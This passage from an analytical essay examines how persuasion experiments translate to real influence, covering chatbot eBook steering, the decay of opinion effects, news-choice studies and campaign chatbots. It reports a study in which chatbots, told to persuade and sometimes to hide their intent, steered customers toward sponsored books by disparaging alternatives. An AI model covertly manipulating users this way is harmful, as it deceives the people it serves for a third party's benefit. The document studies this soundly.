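Shopping differs from donating because the customer already intends to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans from Prolific to pick an eBook to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles, priced at $7.40 on average. The researchers admitted only regular eBook readers, which excluded about 65 per cent of applicants but made the sample more like actual customers.

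Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In an ordinary search that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, which was not a significant increase. When the chatbot was told to persuade, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book, and when it was also told to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent did.

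The chatbots did much of this by talking down the alternatives. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern may partly reflect which customers were easy to steer. But the models also used less analytical language for the books they were promoting, which is another sign that the most effective tactics depend on the outcome being measured.

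To test whether participants wanted the books they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between those who had used a persuasive chatbot and those who had used search. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because participants who had picked sponsored books only to be agreeable should have been more willing to trade them for cash.

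More than 60 per cent of participants preferred a dollar to a book that usually cost several times as much, so the choice of book mattered little to most of them. Steering people between two novels when they don't mind which they get is much easier than changing their vote or selling them a pension. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping theirs fell by a further 5 percentage points in the persuasive conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept them. The share barely changed among people who had used search.

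Participants never received the books. Because of a logistical problem discovered after the data were collected, the researchers paid them the retail price instead. This doesn't affect the result, since participants all expected a book when they chose. They weren't spending their own money, though, which is a bigger difference from ordinary shopping.

This experiment is closer to real use than a political chat in one respect, because people looking for a book have a reason to ask an assistant and read its answer. A retailer whose customers already use its assistant therefore has less trouble reaching people than a campaign does. But the retailer can't learn from the experiment how many of those customers would buy the recommended product at full price.

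### Five to ten months later

"AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue" invited all its participants back in September 2026. About seven in ten people from the three opinion experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policy positions again. Most had held their conversations around ten months earlier, and the rest at least five months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the chat (points) | Effect five to ten months later (points) |
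|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (95% interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

At follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. People returned at similar rates after talking to an AI or a human, and the researchers still found the lead when they checked for uneven dropout. They had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up analysis.

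About four and a half months after the original chat, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice of how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on this second decision. The difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the AI's original 14.7-pence lead could have survived. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters a great deal to a charity that relies on monthly payments, but hardly at all to one that collects the money on the spot.

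The effect on opinions faded quickly at first and then apparently more slowly. The 2025 British follow-up found that 36 per cent of the effect remained after one month. At that monthly rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to less than a tenth of a point after five months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but forecasters shouldn't assume that the first month's rate of decay will continue indefinitely.

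*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or attempts to please the researchers. Someone who moved a slider out of politeness in November has little reason to remember and repeat that answer the following September. This argument is sensible and adds to the direct tests of demand, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that faded, or polite answers that people had no reason to give again, and the follow-up results would be the same in either case. Even the evidence for the 1.9 points is not conclusive, because some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent.

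The AI's effect faded proportionally no more than the humans' did, although so little of either remained that the comparison isn't precise. The researchers had another reason to expect the AI's effect to fade quickly, because long messages arriving within a second leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. The result suggests that the AI's advantage didn't come only from overwhelming people.

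Participants also returned to ordinary life between the two surveys, where they could encounter people and news that contradicted the chatbot. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the beliefs their conspiracy-promoting chatbots had produced, and a campaign's opponents would try to do the same.

Any election forecast therefore depends heavily on the date of the conversation. For a chat held the evening before the vote, the forecast starts from the immediate effect, minus whatever part of it was politeness. For a single chat in January before an autumn vote, it starts from about 2 points, before any allowance for low reach or for the difference between a rating and a ballot. A campaign could try to prevent the decay by talking to the same voters repeatedly, but it would have to persuade them to come back each time.

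## News: forced viewing compared with free choice

Long before persuasive chatbots existed, researchers studying television news had to consider that viewers could leave. In the 1970s, the average American household had about six channels, and many people watched the evening news because little else was on. By 2010 it had more than 130, so anyone bored by politics could watch something else. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Arceneaux and Johnson argued that experiments on partisan news had not adapted to this change, since most still showed the news to every participant.

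The two political scientists expected choice to weaken the influence of channels such as the conservative Fox News and the liberal MSNBC in two ways. One is that most people watch something else, which dilutes the channels' overall effect. In a week of January 2012, the four leading partisan talk shows together drew at most about 7.5 million people a day. About 130 million people vote in American national elections, so the shows reached at most about 6 per cent of voters each day, although more people will have watched at least once in a month.

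The remaining viewers also differ from the people who left. In a Pew survey that Arceneaux and Johnson analysed, about 80 per cent of partisan talk show viewers enjoyed keeping up with the news "a lot", compared with 62 per cent of people who watched ordinary broadcast news. Only 2 or 3 per cent of the talk show viewers gave no opinion of how Barack Obama was doing as president, compared with 28 per cent of people who followed no news. Arceneaux and Johnson adopted Zaller's idea that people with so many settled opinions are harder to persuade.

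### Giving participants a remote control

To test this, they ran experiments in which some participants had to watch a partisan news show and others had to watch entertainment, as in the usual design. They added a group that had a remote control and could switch between all the programmes, as they would at home.

One of these experiments used shows about the American health care debate. In *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America*, Arceneaux reports that forced viewing drove liberals and conservatives further apart, whether or not the show matched their views. The gap widened on questions such as which party would handle the issue better and whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. Participants with a remote control were much less polarized. They had only four programmes to choose from, and Arceneaux expects that a hundred channels would have reduced the effect further.

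The difference could have arisen because fewer people in the remote-control group watched the news. In a further experiment, on taxes for top earners, the researchers therefore asked participants what they liked to watch before assigning them a programme. Partisan news polarized people who preferred entertainment more than people who preferred news. People who preferred news would usually pick a show that agreed with them, and such a show had almost no effect on them. Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that the people partisan news would sway most are also the most likely to avoid it.

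### The arithmetic of choice

Suppose a share *p* of a population would choose to watch a programme or talk to a chatbot, and everyone else would avoid it. A forced-exposure experiment measures a mixture of the two groups, while free choice leaves the avoiders untouched:

*average effect under forced exposure = p × effect on choosers + (1 − p) × effect on avoiders*

*average effect under free choice = p × effect on choosers*

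Here is an invented example. A news site offers a chatbot that argues for a pension reform. Among readers who never see the chatbot, support for the reform averages 50 on a 0–100 scale. Researchers require one random group of readers to use the chatbot, and their support averages 58.5. Another random group can choose between the chatbot and the sports pages. Ten per cent choose the chatbot, and average support across the whole group is 50.4.

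The chatbot moved people by an average of 8.5 points when they had to use it and 0.4 points when they could choose. Only a tenth of the free-choice group used it, so it moved those users by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 points. People who would avoid the chatbot account for the rest of the forced effect, so being made to use it would move them by (8.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.9 = 9 points. A forecast based only on the forced result and the 10 per cent uptake would be 0.85 points, more than twice the actual effect.

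This calculation assumes that the chatbot has the same effect on choosers whether they pick it or have to use it. It also needs a very large sample, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the margin of error by ten. If the 0.4 points had a margin of error of half a point either way, the effect on choosers could be from −1 to 9 points.

Choosers can also be easier to persuade than avoiders. If the chatbot moved choosers by 9 points and avoiders by 4, the average shift under forced exposure would be 4.5 points. Correcting for uptake would then give a forecast of 0.45 points, half the true shift of 0.9. This could easily happen with a chatbot that people consult because they trust AI or haven't made up their minds.

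Free choice can move the whole population further than forced exposure only if exposure would move avoiders in the opposite direction. Suppose 10% of people would choose to use a chatbot, and using it would raise support by 6 points among them but lower it by 1 point among everyone else. Forced exposure would then lower average support by 0.3 points, while free choice would raise it by 0.6. Partisan television may sometimes work like this, since Arceneaux and Johnson found that shows from the other side hardened people's views.

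People who choose partisan news may also return to it. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe a general belief among researchers and commentators that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but build up over several. If the effects do build up, an experiment with a single showing will understate the effect on regular viewers.

When people choose their news, their opinions can also move further apart without changing the average. If Fox News moved its viewers 3 points to the right and MSNBC moved an equal number of viewers 3 points to the left, the two audiences would end up 6 points further apart, but average opinion would stay the same. Researchers forecasting polarization would need to account for this, though those forecasting only who wins an election might safely ignore it.

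Forced viewing can have a real effect on people who would normally avoid a news source, but that effect can be of little use in forecasting the source's influence. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a channel with a very different slant, for 30 days. According to the article *Priority Theme Spotlight* from EGAP, a network of governance researchers, this changed the viewers' beliefs, attitudes and sense of which issues mattered. Regular Fox News viewers would seldom switch to CNN for a month without being paid, so the result is much better evidence of how open they are to persuasion than of CNN's actual influence on them.

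### Recording preferences before randomizing

Researchers can calculate the effects on choosers and avoiders from the group averages when there is one message and one alternative, as in the example, but the averages are not enough when there are two opposing news sources and an entertainment option. In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues solved this by asking people what they would choose and then letting only some of them choose.

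The researchers surveyed 7,298 Americans online. Everyone first said whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. They then answered some unrelated questions, meant to make them less likely to repeat that answer automatically. Half were then allowed to choose an article, and the other half were given one at random. The news articles, edited to be nearly identical apart from their slant, argued for legalizing marijuana (MSNBC) or against it (Fox). Afterward, participants answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into an index. The table shows this index on a 0–100 scale, where higher numbers mean more conservative opinions.

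| Source | Share who picked it under free choice | Effect of having to read Fox instead of MSNBC, among people who said they preferred the source |
|---|---|---|
| Food Network | 30% | 4 points |
| Fox News | 41% | 3.5 points |
| MSNBC | 28% | 1.8 points (could be due to chance) |

As in the television experiments, the effect was largest among people who would have avoided the news, but the groups differed only slightly. Weighting the three effects by the shares in the table gives an average of about 3.1 points for everyone and 2.8 for people who preferred a news source. On these figures, a forced-exposure experiment would overstate the effect on people who choose news by only a little more than a tenth. Nearly all of the correction needed to estimate real-world influence would therefore come from accounting for how many people the news reaches.

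The share of participants who chose news depended heavily on what else was offered. About 70 per cent of the free-choice group picked a news article, but they had only one other option. When De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered several entertainment options in a pretest, such a large majority chose entertainment that the full experiment would have needed a larger sample than the researchers could afford. The share who choose news in an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the share who would choose it on a phone, where there are many more alternatives. Participants also had to read something to complete the survey, whereas people at home can put the phone down.

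Stated preferences weren't perfectly reliable either. Between 81 and 84 per cent of the free-choice group picked the source they had named a few minutes earlier. The researchers calculated that if the people who would have switched could hold any opinion, the true effects might be zero or even run in the opposite direction. Under a milder assumption, the effect on people who prefer entertainment could still be zero if there were a 2-point difference in average opinion between those who say they prefer it and those who actually choose it. After allowing for sampling error, a 1-point difference would be enough. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues cautiously conclude that their findings hold under reasonable violations of the assumption that stated preferences match actual choices, but not under large ones.

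Unreliable answers would be a much bigger problem for a choice that few people make. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 panel members would really open a political chatbot, and 40 of them say so. If 10 per cent of the other 950 also say they would, there are 95 false choosers and 40 real ones. Most of the measured "effect on choosers" would then be an effect on avoiders. Researchers who use this method need to observe some actual choices as well as ask about them.

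In the article experiment, MSNBC's article made people who preferred Fox more liberal, whereas in the television experiments, talk shows from the other side hardened opinions. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that swapping the two audiences' articles would have narrowed the gap between them from 16 points to 10. They deliberately picked a topic on which the parties were not far apart, but the topic probably doesn't fully explain the result, because they found largely similar patterns on three others. A short written article may also provoke people less than a television host attacking their side. A polite chatbot is more like the article in this respect, and in the British and American experiments it persuaded opponents most. Backlash among people who would normally avoid such content therefore seems less likely with chatbots than with partisan television, unless the chatbot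 attacks their side as the hosts do.

### Survey experiments and real announcements

Even people who choose the news may react to it differently at home than in an experiment. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared experiments with actual news coverage of the same facts. In March 2007, they showed random groups in two national online surveys a short passage about Medicare, the American health programme for older people. According to the passage, Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018, long before that of the pension programme Social Security. On 23 April, the programmes' trustees published new estimates and issued a funding warning. The researchers counted 54 newspaper and television stories in the five weeks around the announcement and surveyed people again in the days after it. They repeated the comparison in 2008, when the government introduced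 a new citizenship test for immigrants.

On average, the survey passages raised the share of people who knew the main fact by 17 percentage points. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. Before the Medicare announcement, 47 per cent of one sample knew which fund would run out first, and 45 per cent knew afterwards.

Only about 30 per cent of that sample, and 27 per cent of the sample for the citizenship test, mainly used a news source that had carried the facts. Barabas and Jerit compared the change in knowledge among these people with the change among everyone else. One of the Medicare surveys hadn't asked about news sources, so they used a college degree as a rough substitute. On average, knowledge rose 11 percentage points more in the exposed group, about two thirds of the effect in the survey experiments.

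The gap was wider for beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis or whether immigrants took jobs from people already in the country. Reading the passage shifted these by 7 percentage points on average, while exposure to the real coverage shifted them by about 1. The announcements competed with other news, including the death of Boris Yeltsin and the financial rescue of 2008. Barabas and Jerit also suspect that survey participants think about a message more carefully than people do at home, which would matter more for drawing a conclusion than for remembering a fact.

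The figure for beliefs is very uncertain because it averages only three estimates, of 8, −6 and 2 points, each from a fairly small group. If the estimates are treated as independent, the average has a 95 per cent interval of about −6 to 9 points, which includes the 7 points from the survey experiments. Barabas and Jerit acknowledge that their samples were too small to detect effects of that size reliably. The exposed group had also chosen its own news sources, so it may have differed from everyone else in other ways. The study is good evidence that an effect can be undetectable in the whole public when few people see the news, but weaker evidence that the effect is smaller among those who do see it than in the survey experiments.

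### The same newspaper in the laboratory and at home

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, dealt with the selection problem by randomly assigning people to a setting. They selected 12,000 registered voters who did not subscribe to the local newspaper from around Tallahassee, the capital of Florida. They offered a random half $30 to come to a university laboratory. The 417 who came answered a questionnaire, and a random group of them first read four stories about the governor's plans to cut spending on state employees.

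A random half of the other 6,000 voters received a free month of the Sunday newspaper, which they believed they had won in a drawing. The same four stories appeared in the first two issues. All 6,000 then received the same questionnaire by post, and 1,135 returned it. The two experiments used the same population, stories and questions at almost the same time.

Of the 17 outcomes, six changed significantly in the laboratory and one at home. The settings differed significantly on these four:

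| Outcome | Effect in the laboratory (percentage points) | Effect at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of Governor Rick Scott | −9 | 1 |
| Approves of Scott's handling of the economy | −10 | 0 |
| Names the state budget as the most important issue | 10 | 0 |
| Favours cuts to property and business taxes | −13 | −3 |

Across all 17 outcomes, laboratory effects were on average about 3 points larger, ignoring direction. The smaller laboratory sample could explain part of this gap, because chance differences are larger in small groups. But it can't easily explain why the two settings had similarly small effects on questions that the stories didn't mention, or why the gap grew by nearly 2 points with each additional story relevant to a question.

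This pattern is a reason for caution about chatbot experiments, where the final question is usually about the position the chatbot has just defended. Jerit and colleagues suggest that demand effects are more likely when the link between the argument and the question is that obvious, and that the relevant attitudes are still fresh in people's minds.

Time also seems to have mattered. Among the 448 people who returned the questionnaire early, three of the four differences in the table were no longer statistically significant. This alone would prove little, because significance is harder to reach with a smaller group. But the correlation between the effects at home and those in the laboratory, across the whole set of questions, also rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

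The field figures are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who threw the newspaper away unread. The researchers couldn't measure how many did. The laboratory result would have misled a publisher who wanted to know how free newspapers affect a governor's approval, but the field experiment can't show how much the stories affected people who read them closely at home.

### Reach and persuasiveness of AI news

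The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research on digital persuasion, including AI propaganda, wrongly focuses on persuasiveness rather than reach, which varies much more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more impact than a highly persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

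The British chatbot experiments fit this argument. A 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so it would have the same total impact if it reached only one and a half times as many people. Chatbots told to supply facts would lose their advantage over those told only to be persuasive if they put off just over a fifth of their potential users.

Persuasiveness can still matter more than reach when audiences are similar in size, or when only a few people's opinions count, as on a jury. Reach also needs a careful definition, because a platform may count someone as exposed if a post was on their screen for a second, while experiments measure the effect on people who have read the text. Multiplying the platform's audience by the experiment's effect would greatly overstate the impact. The free newspapers reached nearly every household on the list but did not change the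 governor's approval.

When people get news from a chatbot, the size of *p* depends on how the chatbot's answer reaches them. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in parliament today has chosen the subject and wants an answer, so the relevant effect is the effect on choosers. But the chatbot has less opportunity to persuade a user who only wants to know how the vote went.

Barabas and Jerit's comparison suggests that experiments should predict learning more accurately than changes in opinion, since people exposed to real coverage learned much of what survey participants learned. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong could therefore mislead many of the people who ask about it, even if its slant changes few of their opinions.

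Public chatbot replies can reach people who would not have sought them out. On the social network X, users can call on the platform's chatbot, Grok, in a public thread, for example to ask whether a post is true. Anyone else who reads the thread may also see the answer. These readers resemble the "inadvertent audience" of the 1970s, which saw the evening news because it was on. If thousands of people read an answer that one person requested, a forecast based only on those who ask would leave out most of the people who saw it. The readers may also react differently, because they didn't ask the question and can scroll past the answer.

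De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' design would work well for studying chatbots. Researchers could ask panel members whether they would rather discuss a news story with a chatbot, read an article about it or watch something unrelated to politics. They could then randomly let some people choose and assign the rest to one of the three. To make the choice more realistic, the menu would need many entertainment options, and participants would need to be free to leave at any time without losing their pay. Few would probably pick the chatbot, so the study would need thousands of people in the free-choice group to estimate the chatbot's effect on those who chose it.

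## Campaigns: getting voters to talk to a chatbot

Few people would choose a political chatbot over entertainment, so a campaign that wants to use one has to find the people who would. Chen and colleagues, who ran the tuition experiment, tried to do this in early 2025 with ads on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. They combined the results with those of their survey experiments to estimate what a campaign would pay to change one voter's mind with a chatbot, and compared this with the cost of video ads. A year later, American campaigns were sending millions of texts that invited voters to chat with an AI.

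### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in March 2025 with 5,267 people. They replaced the teacher's much longer video with campaign advertisements, and the chatbot now ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people who supported the position it argued for, compared with an unrelated video.

| Position | Chatbot (percentage points) | Advertisement (percentage points) |
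|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| The federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people should be free to choose restrooms according to their gender identity | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three policies, the chatbot and the advertisements persuaded about the same share of people. On the full five-point rating scale, the advertisements did better by 0.06 points, a gap unlikely to arise by chance.

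The two experiments had 10,417 participants in total. Chen and colleagues report 5,198 people in the first experiment in the text of their preprint, but the groups in their tables add up to 5,150, and only this number fits the total. Hedrih (2026) also gives 5,150 in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* when describing the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

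In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models. This time the chatbots were more persuasive, raising support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. Their effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence on the minimum wage is less direct, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead used the 9.7-point effect from the March experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Such a large reduction is surprising, since the two samples differed only slightly on the traits compared, but the chatbots' effect also exceeds the unadjusted 9.7 points.

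Besides any improvement in the models, having more room to argue probably helped the newer chatbots, since expert debaters could tie with an AI that had to write at human length and speed. The instructions for the original tuition chatbot limited it to 60 words per message, and it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, compared with 614 for the newer ones. Instructions to use facts, which worked best in the British experiments, made no difference overall and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

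### Recruiting people to chat

All these participants had to watch the video or open the chat. Chen and colleagues ran two advertising campaigns on Meta to find out how many people would start a conversation by choice. The first, in February 2025, invited people to talk to a chatbot without pay. The second, in March, offered people $1 to do so.

| | Unpaid invitation | Invitation with $1 |
|---|---|---|
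| People or accounts reached | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Responded to the advertisement | 650 clicks | 248 took the survey |
| Typed at least one message | 55 | 102 |
| Typed at least two messages | Not reported | 73 |
| Cost, excluding computing | $199.74 | $264.35 |

Without payment, one in 264 accounts produced a conversation, counting even a single typed message as one. More than nine in ten clicks did not lead to a conversation. The one-dollar payment raised the rate to one in 81, or one in 113 if a conversation requires two messages.

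In 59 per cent of the chats that followed the paid offer, the user typed nothing, so the median conversation consisted only of the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument. Chen and colleagues paid 168 people a dollar each, but only 102 people had typed anything, so at least 66 were paid without typing. In the tuition experiment, the median participant took four turns and typed almost 100 words.

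Prolific members are also paid, so payment alone can't explain the difference. A member who types nothing risks a rejected submission and a worse record on the site, while a stranger on Facebook has no record to protect. Prolific members are also used to following instructions on a screen. A campaign that pays voters to chat therefore shouldn't expect them to behave like a paid panel.

### The cost per persuaded voter

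The calculation divides what it costs to reach somebody by the effect on that person:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation or view ÷ effect of that conversation or view*

The unpaid invitation cost $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and computing adds about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, based on the follow-up five weeks after the tuition experiment. Gaining one supporter would therefore take 20 conversations and cost about $74. The same calculation gives $53 per supporter for the paid invitation, at $2.64 per conversation, and $48 for Prolific, at $2.39.

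For video, they used a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, which political practitioners had told them was typical of the 2024 campaign. They assumed that only 1 per cent of the effect would persist outside the survey, leaving 0.05 percentage points. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter. According to Hedrih, the published version has almost the same results, with $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

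The comparison treats the two methods very differently. The chatbot keeps 100 per cent of its survey effect, but the video keeps only 1 per cent, the lowest guess from the experts whom Chen and colleagues had asked. At these prices, the cost of persuading a voter by video is simply $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives:

| Share of the video's survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
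|---|---|
| 1% (lowest guess) | $100 |
| 1.4% | $74, same as the unpaid chatbot invitation |
| 2.1% | $48, same as the chatbot on Prolific |
| 14% (median guess) | $7 |
| 60% (highest guess) | $1.67 |

Video becomes cheaper than the chatbot once it keeps more than about 2 per cent of its effect. At the experts' median estimate, it costs about one-seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot method. The comparison also depends on the price of views. In Google's data, unskippable YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1 per cent of its effect.

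Chen and colleagues were cautious about video because real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and experts tend to be overconfident when predicting persuasion. Both reasons also apply to a chatbot. If a conversation with a Facebook user had half the effect measured in the survey, the $74 would rise to $147.

A conversation costs between 48 and 74 times as much as a video view, so it has to be that many times as effective in practice to be equal value for money. In the tests of newer models, chatbots were about 1.4 to 2.3 times as effective as advertisements straight after exposure. Even if that advantage lasted, video would still be cheaper for the same effect. The chatbot would be cheaper only if it kept all of its survey effect while video kept less than about 2 to 5 per cent. That could happen if people at home ignore advertisements but concentrate on a conversation they have started,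 though nobody has measured whether it does.

The assumption that the chatbot keeps its full effect is easier to defend for the Prolific route, since a campaign would be buying almost the same conversation the experiment tested. For Meta, the assumption is a guess, because Chen and colleagues counted the Meta conversations but did not estimate whether they changed anybody's opinion.

Two smaller problems affect the numbers without changing the ranking. The experts estimated how much of a 16-point effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. Chen and colleagues applied that estimate to an effect that had already faded for five weeks, so they deducted the first day's fading twice. They also give the immediate effect on the tuition statement as about 13 points and the lasting effect as 5, but their appendix gives 15.5 and 6.9 points for the chatbot on that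 statement. The lower figures are close to the averages across all three statements in the survey. Using 6.9 points instead of 5 would cut the chatbot costs by a little over a quarter and the video cost by about as much.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the experiment counted people who came to support a tuition policy, and many of them will still vote for the same candidate.

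### How many voters a campaign could reach

Prolific is the cheapest of the three chatbot methods, but a campaign would quickly run out of users to recruit. Conversations with all of its roughly 110,000 active American users would yield about 5,500 additional supporters, spread across the country.

Chen and colleagues based their estimate for Meta on the paid invitation, which reached 8,253 people, 73 of whom typed at least two messages. They estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 additional supporters. They think these figures may be an upper limit, because a university placed the advertisements and people respond more readily to universities than to other senders.

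The paper concludes that video is much easier to scale, but its own assumptions don't support this. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, but at 0.05 percentage points per person, that would add only 21,000 supporters. The intention-to-treat effects are also nearly equal. Of everyone who saw the Meta invitation, 0.88 per cent held a conversation, with an effect of 5 points. That averages 0.044 points per person reached, compared with 0.05 for the video.

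Video has an advantage in scale only if the discount is less severe. At the experts' median of 14 per cent, video would gain 294,000 additional supporters from the same 42 million viewers, an average effect of 0.7 points per person reached, or about 16 times that of the chatbot invitation. Chen and colleagues' conclusion about scale is probably right, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent figure that makes their chatbots look cheap.

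### AI texting in 2026

By the 2026 campaign, several companies were selling a different way to start conversations. A campaign texts voters, and a chatbot answers anyone who replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a human nearly always writes and sends the first message. One of the companies, Convos, trains its agent on client material such as candidate biographies and policies, and encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. California and North Dakota require such a disclosure.

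The largest programme with published numbers took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, which the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily. On Taylor's behalf, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a "virtual assistant" that voters could ask about Taylor's record until election day. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent.

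These figures come from Defend Our Courts, which had paid for the programme and had a strong incentive to present it well. They also don't show how many of the 10,000 had a real conversation, since a reply to a political text can be a question about abortion law or a demand to be left alone.

Other vendors report more replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that about 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. Santalucia also said that the company had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred messages. Both statements can be true if voters received several messages each, or if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations. A forecaster who assumed that 10 per cent of voters talk to the chatbot could overestimate the share tenfold.

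CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, uses chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Tadepalli cites CBS's reporting that 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. People put the phone down between messages, so an hour of texting may not be an hour of attention, but it suggests that a few voters talk for longer than anyone in the panel studies.

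Texting therefore seems to start conversations at a somewhat higher rate than the unpaid Meta invitation, where the rate was 0.4 per cent. In Wisconsin, about one in 110 texts got a reply, so texting would start conversations more cheaply than the unpaid invitation if each text cost less than about 3.3 cents.

None of these numbers measures persuasion. Neither NPR nor Wisconsin Public Radio mentions a randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts, and without one, nobody can tell whether the people who chatted would have voted the same way anyway. People who reply to a text about a liberal judge may have already liked the judge. Persuasion is also not always the purpose. Parsi told CBS News that the chatbots help make people feel "seen and listened to", and vendors also sell information from the chats about voters' concerns.

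Defend Our Courts could not have measured the chatbot's effect by withholding the texts from a random half of its list, because the effect would be too small to detect. If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had the same effect as those in the American election experiment, which shifted stated vote choice by about 2 percentage points, the result would be 200 votes among 1.1 million people, an average of 0.018 points. Even with a record of how everyone voted, chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 0.1 points, more than five times the expected effect.

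A better test would randomize people after they reply. Half would get the persuasive chatbot and half a chatbot that only answers questions about polling places and opening hours. The 99 per cent who don't reply would then no longer dilute the effect. With 5,000 people in each group, a campaign that knew how everyone voted could reliably detect an effect of about 3 percentage points. Votes are secret, so it would have to survey people instead. If one in ten answered, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 9 points. To detect smaller effects, Convos would have to pool results from many of the campaigns it works with, of which there were roughly 50 in July 2026.

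This test would miss any effect of the opening text. The Wisconsin message named a candidate and reminded people to vote on Tuesday, and many more people will have read it than replied. A tiny effect on a million readers could outweigh a large one on 10,000 people who chatted. Measuring the opening text's effect would require the first test, with a far longer list.

### Earlier experiments on campaigning

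Researchers have run many randomized tests of older campaign methods. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla (who later worked on the chatbot studies) and David Broockman, analysed 49 field experiments, in which campaigns sent canvassers, letters or calls to a random part of a list of real voters. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

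Kalla and Broockman found two kinds of exception. Some campaigns persuaded people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding voters who might care. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it faded before people voted. Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

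Similarly, in the chatbot experiments, chatbots moved people far more on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the choice between Harris and Trump. A chatbot is therefore more promising in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, officially nonpartisan and with many undecided voters two months beforehand, than in a presidential election. If its effect there matched the 10 to 23 points in the Massachusetts experiment, the 10,000 conversations would have gained 1,000 to 2,300 votes. That is few compared with the 1.1 million people on the list, but enough to matter in some close elections.

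Panel experiments don't always exaggerate, even though the average effect in the field is zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 members of an online panel watched either real campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. Although participants had to watch and were asked their opinions immediately afterwards, the effects were small. The advertisements shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point, and the effects varied little with the advertisement, the viewer or the stage of the campaign.

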